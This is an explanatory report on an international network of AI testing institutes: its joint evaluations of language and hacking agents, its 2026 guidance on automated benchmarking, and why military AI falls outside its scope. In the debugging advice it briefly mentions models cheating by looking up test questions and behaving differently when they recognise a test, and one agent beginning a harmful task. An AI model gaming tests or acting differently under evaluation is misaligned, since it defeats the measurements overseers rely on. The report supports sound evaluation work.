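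Both automated graders disagreed with people more often than the one in the second exercise had. Agents are probably harder to grade, since the grader has to follow a long series of actions and not just read a reply. One agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People marked that as a failure because the agent had already started, while some automated graders passed it because it had not finished. But Singapore had also changed the procedure after complaints about the second exercise, keeping the automated grades separate from the sheets on which people entered theirs. If the automated grades had previously swayed people, the earlier figures made the automated grader look better than it was.

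The French institute found a possible improvement to the grader's instructions, which told the grader to judge whether the user's request was malicious, even though the testers already knew. Graders sometimes got this wrong, and one classified a request to transfer money from stolen accounts as innocent. The institute wrote a version without this step but tried it only as a proof of concept.

### Hacking tasks, settings and broken computers

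The British institute had already led a cybersecurity test in the second exercise. It gave Mistral Large 40 hacking tasks from a public collection called Cybench, in English and Korean, with ten attempts at each task in each language. It also ran 13,000 prompts from a French collection ten times each. The network published no success rates, but it concluded that agreeing on prompts and software beforehand had saved members much of the work they had needed to reconcile results after the pilot.

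In the third exercise, the British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office tested two downloadable models, which Seah and colleagues call Model E and Model F, on Cybench and on 79 easier tasks from a collection called Intercode. In these tasks, the agent breaks into a system or cracks a code to find a hidden piece of text, so grading is simple. With the standard prompt, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode tasks and 10.5% of the Cybench tasks, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. These scores look very dated next to Claude Mythos Preview's results in 2026.

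The testers then changed one setting at a time. Temperature clearly affected only one model. When they raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions on the Intercode tasks, but its average score fell by 39%. Temperature hardly affected Model F, probably because its other settings already ruled out unlikely words. (The list of key findings at the end of the cybersecurity chapter swaps the two models, and UK AISI repeated the error.) The Korean institute varied the temperature on the fraud and leak tasks with a third model and found no significant difference.

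Doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens helped Model E solve almost no additional Cybench tasks, even though it had reached the limit in 81% of its failed attempts, because it had been repeating itself. Model F more often gave up early. A higher limit was a waste of money for these models, but a more capable model might use the extra tokens, so testers should repeat the check with each new generation.

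When the agents lost their Python tool, they ran Python from the command line instead. They needed far more tokens on Intercode, 13 times as many for Model E and 120 times as many for Model F, but their success rates fell only slightly. A statistical analysis of all the variations found no significant effect from changing the prompt or removing a single tool. This qualifies the pilot's finding that small differences in method can have a large impact. Testers can rarely tell which differences matter without trying them, so the members suggested quick trials on a few tasks before a full evaluation.

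Faulty test computers may have mattered more. A search of the records found signs of trouble, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of Model E's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. Stronger models might have worked around many of these faults, but a tester who looked only at the final scores would have blamed the models for all the resulting failures.

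Chance also had a large effect on the results. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did so on 39. Two institutes that ran each task once, with identical settings, would disagree about which tasks a model could do. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The main results on languages, fraud and leaks came from single runs, so small differences between languages in those tests mean little. In the agent test, a difference of two percentage points was about three tasks.

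### Who designed the tests, and who ran them

Members did very different jobs in the joint exercises. Adan and colleagues reviewed the reports and found that the leading institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results in every exercise. Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran theirs in the third. The United States, a leader of the pilot, did not take part in the third exercise, although the cybersecurity testers used its version of Cybench.

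Kenya's role grew from the second exercise, when its staff graded and analysed the Kiswahili responses, to the third, when they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, such as phishing and impersonation, and helped analyse the hacking attempts. Adan and colleagues refer to a Kenyan AI safety institute with a permanent evaluation team, which makes Kenya's place in the network a little clearer than the official announcements do. But they found no record of the institute running a model. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks and supplied the grading rules, and the automated graders then did particularly badly in Kiswahili.

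Adan and colleagues argue that Kenya therefore takes part without control, because it can contribute tasks but cannot decide what counts as a harm or repeat the evaluation by itself. Poverty alone does not explain this, because Canada has no recorded model runs either. The reports do not show whether the two countries wanted a larger role, and they may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

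Dividing the work among the institutes also makes errors harder to catch. In the pilot, Singapore discovered its error in the arithmetic test because two other institutes had run the same test and got higher scores. The later exercises had fewer such checks. In the ten-language test, Australia repeated the Mandarin part and Japan repeated the Japanese part, but there is no record of another institute repeating the other eight.

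## What does the network advise on how to evaluate AI models?

The network published two texts in 2026 on how to evaluate AI models. In February it listed the principles its members agreed on and the questions they had not settled. In July it published a step-by-step procedure. The procedure covers only tests that software or an AI model can grade, and it doesn't cover how to interpret the scores. Even so, a new testing firm that followed it would avoid many of the mistakes the institutes made in their joint exercises.

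### What the members agreed in February

The February text, which the AI Security Institute published after the San Diego meeting, has eight points of agreement. Several are ordinary scientific practice. Testers should state their objective beforehand, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check the quality of their results and say how uncertain they are. They should also decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in everyday use, and consider how it performs in different languages and cultures. Reports should describe each evaluation separately and explain the main findings in terms a non-specialist can understand.

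The members left five questions open: whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the model could cause harm, what to do first when money is short, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems.

NIST called the agreement a "preliminary consensus" and said it reflected much of the American centre's work. Two weeks earlier, the centre had released a draft guide for public comment, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The network's July document builds on that draft and repeatedly refers readers to it for details. The American centre has therefore influenced the network's advice more than one would expect given its small budget.

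### Deciding what to measure

*Best Practice*, the July document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for independent testers who use existing tests rather than write their own. For example, a water company that wants an AI assistant to answer its security staff's questions might hire a testing firm to find out whether a particular model knows enough about cybersecurity.

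The firm starts with the objective, which is to find out whether staff could rely on the model's answers. A government worried about hackers would have a different objective and need a different test, even if it also called its subject "cybersecurity".

Next, the firm defines the construct, the specific ability it wants to measure. It could define this as the ability to answer questions that a certified security engineer at a water plant should be able to answer, which is more precise than "knowledge of cybersecurity." The members advise testers to state what the definition excludes, which here is the ability to carry out an attack or a repair. They also advise measuring the parts of an ability separately, because an average could hide a serious weakness in one of them. The water company, for example, needs a model that knows about computer security in general, the products the company has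 bought and the systems that control its pumps.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A model can do well at one ability and poorly at a similar one. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, found that leading models scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge but only 20–40% in exercises where they had to attack other systems while defending their own. Those scores are out of date, but the testing firm still could not conclude from a good score on a knowledge test that a model could defend the plant.

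The network's checklist for validity closely follows the one in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 445 articles that introduced tests for language models. Only 53% of the articles gave evidence that the test measured what its creators claimed, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A firm that picks a published test will often have to check its validity and do the statistical analysis itself.

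### Choosing a benchmark

A benchmark is a ready-made set of questions or tasks with a method of scoring. The members suggest surveying public benchmarks, reading some of their questions and recording what each benchmark can and cannot show.

*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) is one candidate for the water company. It uses practice questions for professional exams and tests several kinds of knowledge separately, as the company needs. The best models were close to perfect on older tests of general computer security. No model scored above 62.4% on questions about products from Fortinet, a firewall maker, and only one reached the usual pass mark of 80% on questions about a formal standard for securing industrial control systems.

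The older tests were saturated, meaning that the best models all scored too high to be told apart. Keppler and colleagues made a harder version of their own benchmark by removing every question that at least two of three small models could answer, about half of the total. But the models they tested are well behind today's, so the firm would have to check whether the harder questions still separate current models. Practical tests become saturated too. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow hacking tests.

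Contamination is a more serious problem for this benchmark. If a model has seen the test questions during training, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Keppler and colleagues took their questions from public websites for exam candidates and do not republish the full text, but developers may already have trained models on those websites.

Testers can look for signs of contamination. For *AICrypto* (2025), a cryptography benchmark, researchers searched the web for each of 135 multiple-choice questions and found little matching text for most of them. They also compared 85 hacking challenges with official solutions online to 65 without. Models did no better on the challenges with published solutions, and tended to do worse. This is only partly reassuring, because those challenges may have been harder.

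The firm should record two other weaknesses of the exam questions. Candidates tend to share questions they found hard or surprising, so the collection is not a fair sample of what an engineer needs to know. The 80% pass mark is also a poor measure of human performance, because Keppler and colleagues did not measure how well people do on these questions.

### Designing the protocol

The protocol is the full set of procedures for the test, from the wording of the prompts to the scoring. The members want it to allow fair comparisons, resemble real use and limit costs.

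For a fair comparison, the firm has to score every model's answers by the same rules, but it does not always have to use the same prompts. If the company will use one fixed prompt whatever model it buys, the firm should test every model with that prompt. If the firm wants to know the best each model can do, it should adapt the prompt to each, because wording that suits one model may work poorly for another.

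External validity means that results hold outside the test. Keppler and colleagues showed the models five worked examples before each question and gave them a list of possible answers. An engineer asking for help with a failing firewall will provide neither. The firm could rewrite some questions without the list, but a person or another AI model would then have to grade the answers. The members warn that automation can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can score easily. They advise checking an AI grader against people on a representative sample. The poor results in Japanese in the second joint exercise support this advice.

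The scoring rule also affects what the test measures. A model that succeeds on 30% of independent attempts at a task has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The 30% figure matters to an engineer who asks once and acts on the answer, while the 97% figure matters more to a government worried about an attacker who can keep trying.

### Eliciting what the model can do

The firm can now turn to elicitation. Some of the exam questions have several correct options, and an answer counts only if it includes all of them and no wrong ones. A model that always picks only one option will fail questions it could have answered. Its safeguards may also make it refuse a question about attack methods, which the software will count as a wrong answer. Poor elicitation understates what a model can do because it adds failures like these, which are unrelated to the ability being tested. A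 clearer instruction can remove some of them without teaching the model anything about cybersecurity.

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved a model's performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training would have. Testers can, for example, generate several answers and choose the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another's work.

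Testers can also let a model work for longer. Doubling the token limit hardly helped in the network's 2025 test of hacking agents, but newer models make better use of extra tokens. According to the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of its hacking tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The institute warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to change a risk assessment.

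The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* later estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing a hacking task that would take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks of about 14 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the paper behind these findings, therefore recommends reporting how performance changes with computing power, not just a single score.

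More computing power does not help with every task. On a health care benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. The institute thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A model that has never learned the name of a Fortinet setting probably cannot work it out with more tokens, so the water company's test would need a much smaller token budget.

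Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If the firm tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the best score, the winning prompt may suit only those questions. The members call this kind of error one of the most common and consequential in elicitation. They advise dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for initial experiments, 70–80% for adjusting the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. The firm must not look at the last set until it has finished making changes.

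This advice can leave too few questions for the final test. With 500 questions, the firm might use 5 for experiments and 375 for adjustments, which leaves 120 for the final test. If the model answers 100 of these correctly, it scores 83%. But the 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck of which questions were in the test, runs from about 76% to 89%, so the firm cannot tell whether the model would reach the 80% pass mark on other questions of the same kind. The members say that their percentages are only a rule of thumb. Here the firm would do better to use about 100 questions for adjustments and keep nearly 400 for the final test. That would narrow the range to about 79% to 87%.

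### Running, logging and debugging

Before the full run, the firm writes the evaluation code and labels each version so it can trace every result to the code that produced it. The members recommend existing software, such as the British institute's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, because code written from scratch is more likely to contain errors. The firm then tries a few questions, fixes what goes wrong and gradually moves to larger runs.

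An evaluation log should record the model's full inputs and outputs, the scores, the settings, the version of the model and the company that hosts it. Two companies can offer the same model with different abilities, because one may use a compressed version or limit how much text the model can take in.

Debugging continues throughout the run. The members advise reading the records, especially of failures and strange answers, and looking for several common problems:

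- The model may cheat. If it has internet access, it could look up the exam questions, so the firm should cut off access unless the test requires it.
- The model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Testers should report any remarks that suggest this, but a model that makes no such remark may still have noticed.
- It may misunderstand the instructions, give its answer in the wrong format or refuse in a way that the software does not recognise.
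- The hosting company may be running a faulty or weakened copy of the model.

The members suggest checking for a weakened copy of a model by comparing its results on the small experimental set with the developer's published scores. With only five questions, this can reveal only large faults, because a model that normally gets 83% right would still get at least two of the five wrong about one time in five.

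### What the procedure leaves out

At the end, the water company would have a fairly reliable measure of what the model knows. It would need methods that the July document does not cover to answer other questions.

| Method left out | What it could tell the water company |
|---|---|
| Red-team testing | Whether an attacker could get past the model's safeguards |
| Agent evaluation | Whether the model could find and repair a fault using the company's tools |
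| Expert assessment | Whether it could do specialised work to a professional standard |
| Propensity evaluation | How likely it is to behave in a certain way, such as ignoring a restriction |
| Human uplift study | Whether engineers would do better with the model than with an internet search |

The guide therefore leaves out much of the institutes' most important work, including the British tests of how Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra act in simulations. The British institute listed agent evaluations and human uplift studies among its methods when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The members chose automated tests for their first guide because new testing firms will probably start with them, and may cover other methods later.

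The document also gives no advice on building a new test or interpreting the results. The American draft has a third part on analysis and reporting, but the network's document ends with debugging. The testing firm would have a score of 83% but no guidance on whether that is good enough for a water plant. The procedure also has no step for other languages, although the members had agreed in February that evaluators should consider them and had devoted much of two joint exercises to the subject.

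### Whole systems, secrecy and small budgets

The members' accompanying papers fill some of these gaps. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) deals with the product that people use, which may combine a model with company documents, filters and other software. A model that does badly on Fortinet questions might answer them well if the water company's finished assistant could search the Fortinet manuals. The assistant might also fail in new ways, such as by opening the wrong manual or revealing a password from the company's files.

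Singapore therefore advises testers to use the system as its users would, with the same tools, filters and memory, but to keep it isolated from live equipment. For an agent, they should check the result, the steps that led to it, and whether the agent's actions match its report of them. The paper also advises testers to identify failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and to keep fixing and retesting until they disappear. For everything else, testers can compare the system with an earlier version, a similar product or a person doing the same job. The institute accepts that results from such specific tests are hard to compare across systems.

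Canada's institute discusses secrecy in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by its parent department, ISED. It favours as much openness as possible, including about any ties between the tester and the developer, but would withhold dangerous material, ways to defeat safeguards and some test questions. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more than the public, and developers could receive details of the weaknesses they need to fix.

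Withholding questions protects a test from contamination but makes the results harder for others to check. The Canadian institute suggests that impartial bodies, such as the network's members, keep part of each benchmark secret. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the secret ones, it was probably trained on the public ones. The institute thinks the secret part would have to be large, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. Evaluators still disagree about how large it should be.

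France's institute advises testers with little money to start from the decision the evaluation will inform and ask which results would change it. They should run light tests first and look further only if they find something, according to AISI's summary. For example, if the water company has already ruled out models that cannot answer Fortinet questions, the firm could test those questions first and stop if the model fails. The EU AI Office co-wrote a paper in *Science* on a related problem, how to learn enough about a model's risks without overburdening its developer, as the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) reports. The Canadian paper also mentions a post by the office's safety unit on which risks or opportunities an evaluation should test for, so members have now written about all five of February's open questions.

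### The next guide

For the guidance on agents that they plan next, the members can draw on their third joint exercise.

The cost of long runs will be one of the harder problems. At the British institute's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at a hacking task cost about $10 on average, so ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost around $10,000 per model. A national institute can afford that, but a small testing firm might have to use a lower limit and risk underestimating the model. The British institute is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but it still lists this as an open question.

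## Do the network's documents exclude military AI?

None of the network's main documents prohibits work on military AI. The members have kept to civilian AI because the network grew out of a summit with a civilian agenda and each institute works under a mandate from its own government. By contrast, governments have explicitly excluded military AI from an EU law, a Council of Europe treaty and a United Nations resolution.

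### The network's own texts

Four texts cover the network's purpose and work: the Seoul Statement of Intent, the mission statement, the announcement of the new name and the first guide for evaluators. None of them contains the words "military", "defence" or "national security".

| Text | Date | Closest thing to a limit on subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Statement of Intent | May 2024 | Praise for work on "commercially and publicly available AI systems" |
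| Mission statement | November 2024 | Joint work is to be "in line with our mandates" |
| Announcement of the new name | December 2025 | A focus on the science of measurement and evaluation |
| Guide to automated evaluation | July 2026 | A list of test methods that the guide does not cover |

In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes said they aimed to study the risks and capabilities of "advanced AI systems". They did not define the term, which is broad enough to include military systems. They listed peace among the things that AI could enhance and called for cooperation on "safety, security, inclusivity, and trust", but did not explain whose security they meant.

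The only restriction on the subjects of the members' joint work is the phrase "in line with our mandates". It sets no common limit, because what it rules out depends on each of the ten members' mandates. The EU AI Office implements a law that excludes military systems, while the American centre has to lead national security testing. Kenya had no institute when it joined, so it is unclear which mandate the phrase referred to. A member whose mandate forbids military work can use the phrase to stay out of a project, but the phrase does not stop the other nine from going ahead.

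The Seoul Statement comes closer to setting a civilian limit. In the text published by the UK government, the eleven signatories commended public bodies that advance safety "for commercially and publicly available AI systems". A targeting program that a defence ministry commissions for itself is neither commercially nor publicly available. The network's members said in their mission statement that they were building on the Seoul Statement, so one could argue that they adopted this limit too.

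The argument is weak. The signatories used the phrase to describe existing institutes but did not repeat it in the paragraph announcing their ambition to build a network. Six months later, the members left it out of the mission statement. Even if the phrase did bind them, it would exclude only systems made specially for armed forces. An army can also buy a commercial model, which remains commercially available after the sale.

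When the network changed its name, its members did not draw a boundary between civilian and military AI. In the UK Government announcement, officials talked about public trust, new jobs and the adoption of AI. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of the British institute, said that evaluation had to be global because companies develop and deploy advanced AI globally. The new focus on measurement gives the members less reason than "safety" did to limit their work to civilian uses, because a good method for checking an automated grader works equally well in a hospital and an army headquarters.

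The July 2026 guide is the only one of the four texts with a section on scope, so an exclusion of military AI would most naturally appear there. In that section, the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science exclude several test methods, but no field of use. Their examples include a hiring tool, a customer-facing application and the risk that a model will help hackers. They also expect both governments and businesses to need evaluators when deciding how to adopt AI, and governments include defence ministries. A testing firm could follow the guide to test how much a model knows about military supply rules, just as it could for the water company.

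Nor did AISI mention any such boundary when it reported the members' plans for further guidance on agents.

### Where the civilian scope comes from

The civilian focus goes back to the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, written beforehand, described the two categories of risk the British organisers had chosen. The first was misuse, such as a "bad actor" using AI to carry out a biological or cyber attack or to interfere with critical systems. The organisers wanted countries to cooperate in particular against "misuse of models by non-state actors". The second was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to act in line with their values and intentions.

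An army that uses AI as its government intends fits neither category, because it is a state actor and is still in control of the AI. The second category could include some military accidents, since an agent that escapes its operators' control is dangerous whether they are civilian or military. But the organisers did not mention such accidents.

The organisers also listed risks they were leaving to others, which were misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation. They thought existing international processes and national governments could deal with these better, and pointed to work at the OECD, the Council of Europe and elsewhere. Military AI is not on this list either, so the organisers neither took it on nor passed it to another forum. The Council of Europe could not have taken it on anyway, because its founding statute excludes national defence from its remit.

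The organisers' definition of safety did not exclude armed forces either. They noted that AI safety had no universally agreed definition and suggested "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms could be deliberate or accidental, and could affect anyone from a single person to the whole world. If an air force bombs the wrong building because an AI program misread an image, that is a harm from AI, so the definition covered military AI even though the organisers left it out of their summit.

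*Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, Boulanin's chapter in the 2024 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), confirms that the Bletchley summit dealt only with civilian applications and "did not touch on military end-use". Governments had held a separate summit on military AI in The Hague in February 2023. Boulanin is describing what happened at Bletchley, not a rule that the participants adopted. The summit did discuss threats to peace and security, but only those from civilian AI, including its misuse for violent purposes.

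This agenda reached the network through a series of references. The Seoul signatories acknowledged the chair's statement from the Bletchley session on testing, and the network's members affirmed the Seoul Statement. In the record of the testing session, the UK government names national security as a critical area for tests, but it is concerned with harmful things a model might be able to do and does not discuss how armed forces use AI. None of the earlier texts limited the agenda to civilian AI, so the later ones had no such limit to inherit.

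The agenda also changed at the testing session, where leaders added "societal risks" to the subjects for evaluation, although the organisers had wanted to concentrate on misuse and loss of control. The network then began its research with AI-generated content, which overlaps with misinformation, a subject the organisers had left to others. If the members could take up that subject without formally widening their scope, the Bletchley agenda can hardly bar them from taking up military AI.

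### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act explicitly excludes military AI. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems in so far as they are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* reports that negotiators settled the wording late in their talks. Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* but kept that wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

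The word "exclusively" has practical consequences. Suppose a company makes a program that recognises vehicles in drone footage:

- If the company sells the program only to armed forces for military use, the Act does not apply.
- If it sells the same program to armed forces and to traffic authorities, it has to comply with the Act. The armed forces may still use the program, and the Act does not govern their military use of it.
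- If it sells the program only to traffic authorities, and an army later obtains a copy and adapts it, the Act does not govern the army's use.

The last two cases follow from recital 24, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act. DATUREX, a German data protection firm, quotes part of it on its website. The European Commission summarises the exemption less exactly, as covering systems "exclusively designed" for these purposes. That wording would not cover the third case, because the company designed its program for traffic.

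The exclusion is directly relevant to the network because the EU AI Office is a member. However, the exclusion applies to AI systems, while the office's main powers are over general-purpose models, which the Act defines separately as models that developers can build into many different systems. A model that anyone can buy is not exclusively military, so the office can probably evaluate it even if an army also uses it. The office could not apply the Act to a planning assistant that the army had built on the model for its own use.

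### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, excluded defence more broadly and did not limit this to AI used exclusively for defence. Article 3(4) of its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

The Council of Europe (2024) explains in the report accompanying the treaty that the drafters borrowed this language from the Council's statute. The Council also points out that other international law still covers AI in national defence. An army's use of AI can therefore fall outside the treaty and still break the law.

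The drafters treated national security differently. A government "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, but it may choose to. Either way, those activities must respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. The European Commission (2025), in a proposal for a decision by EU governments, describes national security activities simply as "excluded", which obscures the fact that governments can choose to include them. The treaty still covers dual-use systems insofar as their intended uses are unrelated to national security.

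Seven of the network's ten members helped negotiate the Council of Europe's treaty. France and the United Kingdom belong to the Council, and Australia, Canada, Japan, the United States and the EU also joined the negotiations. The Council adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. Most of the governments that signed the Seoul Statement could therefore have copied the treaty's one-sentence defence exclusion, but they did not. A treaty creates legal duties, so governments have good reason to specify where those duties end. They had less reason to do so in a non-binding statement of intent, so the omission does not show that they wanted the option of including military AI.

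### The United Nations panel

The UN case is a better comparison because it concerns a body that studies AI and cannot regulate it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in a yearly report. It also set up an annual meeting on AI governance, the Global Dialogue. The panel's reports may not prescribe policy, so the panel has no more power over companies or armies than the network does. Yet the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the activities of both bodies to "the non-military domain".

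The negotiators made this limit stricter from draft to draft. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments had decided to create the panel. A panel member could therefore have argued that the experts were free to study weapons. Under the third revision, the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI, which still left some room for argument. By the fourth, dated 17 July 2025, the negotiators had replaced "focuses on" with "limited to" and applied the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly adopted that version almost word for word.

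The limit appears in the preamble, and none of the resolution's twelve numbered paragraphs mentions military AI. That placement might matter legally, but the meaning is clear enough. Some governments evidently thought that even a panel without powers needed an explicit limit. The network's members have published nothing comparable about their own work.

### What it would take to change the limit

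The network's scope is civilian because its documents omit military AI, it inherited its agenda from Bletchley, and its members' mandates may contain limits of their own. Removing any of the other three exclusions would take a formal decision. The EU would have to amend the AI Act, which requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of Parliament and the member states. Governments would have to amend the Council of Europe's treaty, and the organisation's statute contains the same restriction. The General Assembly could change the UN panel's mandate with a new resolution. It has already scheduled a review of the panel's terms of reference for the session that begins in September 2027.

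The network's members could work on military AI, for example by including a military supply problem in their next joint test, without contradicting any of the four texts. They reach common positions by consensus, so one reluctant government could probably block joint guidance on military AI. It would have more trouble stopping a project among willing members, because the others can stay out. The main obstacles would be national. The EU AI Office would struggle to justify work on purely military systems under a law that does not apply to such systems, and other members might need new instructions from their governments. Several members already have ties to defence bodies, so the change might be small for them.

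The same omission means that the members have not promised to keep their work civilian. An expert on the UN panel can cite the resolution to decline a request to assess a weapon, but a scientist who helps the network write a test has no such sentence to cite.

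## Why was military AI left out?

The network's main documents never mention military AI, so they give no reason for leaving it out. Six explanations are plausible. Politicians and researchers have proposed some of them, usually to explain the Bletchley summit or other AI agreements, and the rest are inferred from how governments behave. The best supported is that the summit's British organisers defined the problem as dangerous models and malicious users, and the institutes then built their tests around that definition. China's attendance at the summit plausibly explains the summit's agenda, but it is a poor explanation for the network's.

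### Other forums were already discussing it

Boulanin writes that Bletchley's civilian scope "was interpreted as" an effort not to repeat or compete with existing talks, including the EU's work on AI rules and the UN's debates on military AI. He does not say who interpreted it that way and cites no British official who confirmed it.

Military AI may have been left out because governments were already discussing it elsewhere, and British officials had little to gain from opening the same disputes in another forum. By 2023 diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for ten years. In February of that year the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on military AI, known as REAIM, which representatives of 80 governments attended. In July Britain chaired the UN Security Council's first session on AI. On 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened, a committee of the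 UN General Assembly voted 164 to 5 to put autonomous weapons on the Assembly's future agenda, with Britain in favour.

The organisers did argue in writing that other forums were already working on some issues, but only about the risks they left to others, such as misinformation and bias. The UK government's scope paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), said the summit should be "complementary and not duplicative" of existing work on those risks. In *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023), governments similarly welcomed work in "existing fora" on human rights, fairness, privacy and similar matters. The same reasoning could easily cover military AI, but neither text applies it that way.

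For the network, the best evidence comes from South Korea, a founding member that held separate meetings on civilian and military AI in 2024. It co-hosted the AI summit where governments declared their ambition to build the network, and it hosted the second REAIM summit, which covered military AI. SIPRI's review of that year also treats the two as separate efforts.

Still, the network would have duplicated little of the diplomats' work, because diplomats at the UN and REAIM argue about rules and principles, while the institutes design and run tests. Two institutes could have compared ways of testing a military supply planner, for example, without repeating anything the diplomats in Geneva were doing. The members also did not always avoid subjects that others were handling. They began their joint research with one of them, AI-generated content.

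### China's seat at Bletchley

In August 2023 the British MP Darren Jones predicted in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* that "the military aspect will be off the agenda" if China attended. He expected the subject to be too difficult because of tension between China and the United States and the importance of arms manufacturing to the British economy. China attended, and the summit did not discuss military uses.

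Jones's explanation could be wrong, but CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lends it some support. Its author, Michael Frank, noticed that the discussion of cyberattacks seemed to be limited to attackers who do not work for a state, although many people working on AI and cybersecurity in Washington saw China as a major concern. Frank thought it would have been "incongruous" for Britain to work so hard to include China and then let the talks turn into an argument between rivals. If the participants avoided accusations of state hacking for that reason, they had even more reason to avoid discussing weapons.

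China's presence at Bletchley can at most help explain the agenda that the network inherited. China has never belonged to the network or to the smaller group of governments from which it grew. At Bletchley, that group already planned to work on testing with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", in the words of the UK government's record. If China's presence had been the only obstacle, the group could have taken up military AI at any time in the following three years.

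Jones had thought that even without China, governments would probably discuss military AI but reach no conclusion. He pointed to the UN deadlock over autonomous weapons, which he said Britain had helped to cause. The arms industry would also be important to Britain whoever came to the summit. Several of the network's members export weapons and might not want common tests that their products could fail, but no known document connects this interest to the network.

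Governments can discuss military AI with China present. Chinese diplomats take part in the UN talks, and China was among the 85 countries at the third REAIM summit in February 2026. Agreement is harder to reach. Only 35 countries signed that summit's declaration, and China and the United States both declined, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Canada, France, Britain and South Korea signed. If the network's members tried to agree on military AI today, the United States might be the first obstacle.

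### Defence as a national power with its own law

Governments have explained in writing why they kept defence out of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's original proposal excluded AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. In 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member governments, added an exclusion for national security in a compromise text and gave reasons for both exclusions.

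The Slovenian text says that public international law governs the defence policies of the EU and its members and is "therefore the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in military activities, including the use of lethal force. The relevant part of that law is mainly international humanitarian law, which covers conduct in armed conflict. For national security, the text refers to the EU's founding treaty, which states that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state.

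The text and the objections to it appear in ECNL's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law that seven other groups endorsed, among them Access Now and AlgorithmWatch. They accepted an exemption for military operations but wanted to narrow it, and they opposed a blanket exemption for national security. They had several objections:

- Nobody had defined "military purposes". If soldiers on a peacekeeping mission used facial recognition on a crowd, it was unclear whether the Act would apply.
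- The EU's highest court had ruled that a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security.
- The Act would not tell governments what security policy to have. It set basic requirements for products, such as accuracy and robustness, and these seemed especially necessary where mistakes could do great harm.
- The same product can serve the police and the intelligence services. The groups gave the example of Pegasus, a spyware program nominally meant for national security that police forces had allegedly used too.

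The third objection bears most directly on the network. International humanitarian law requires an army to distinguish civilians from combatants, but it contains no procedure for measuring how often an image-recognition program mistakes a tractor for a tank. Somebody has to measure that before a lawyer can judge whether the army may use the program. The Slovenian argument is therefore a poor argument against testing, though it may justify keeping a market regulator away from armies.

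The legal argument also serves a political purpose, because governments want to keep their freedom to decide how they fight. In the UK's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), ministers wrote, "Our priority is to maximise our military capability", and refused to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. They said existing law already prohibited the irresponsible conduct that worried the committee, and they feared that any official definition would become the starting point for a ban.

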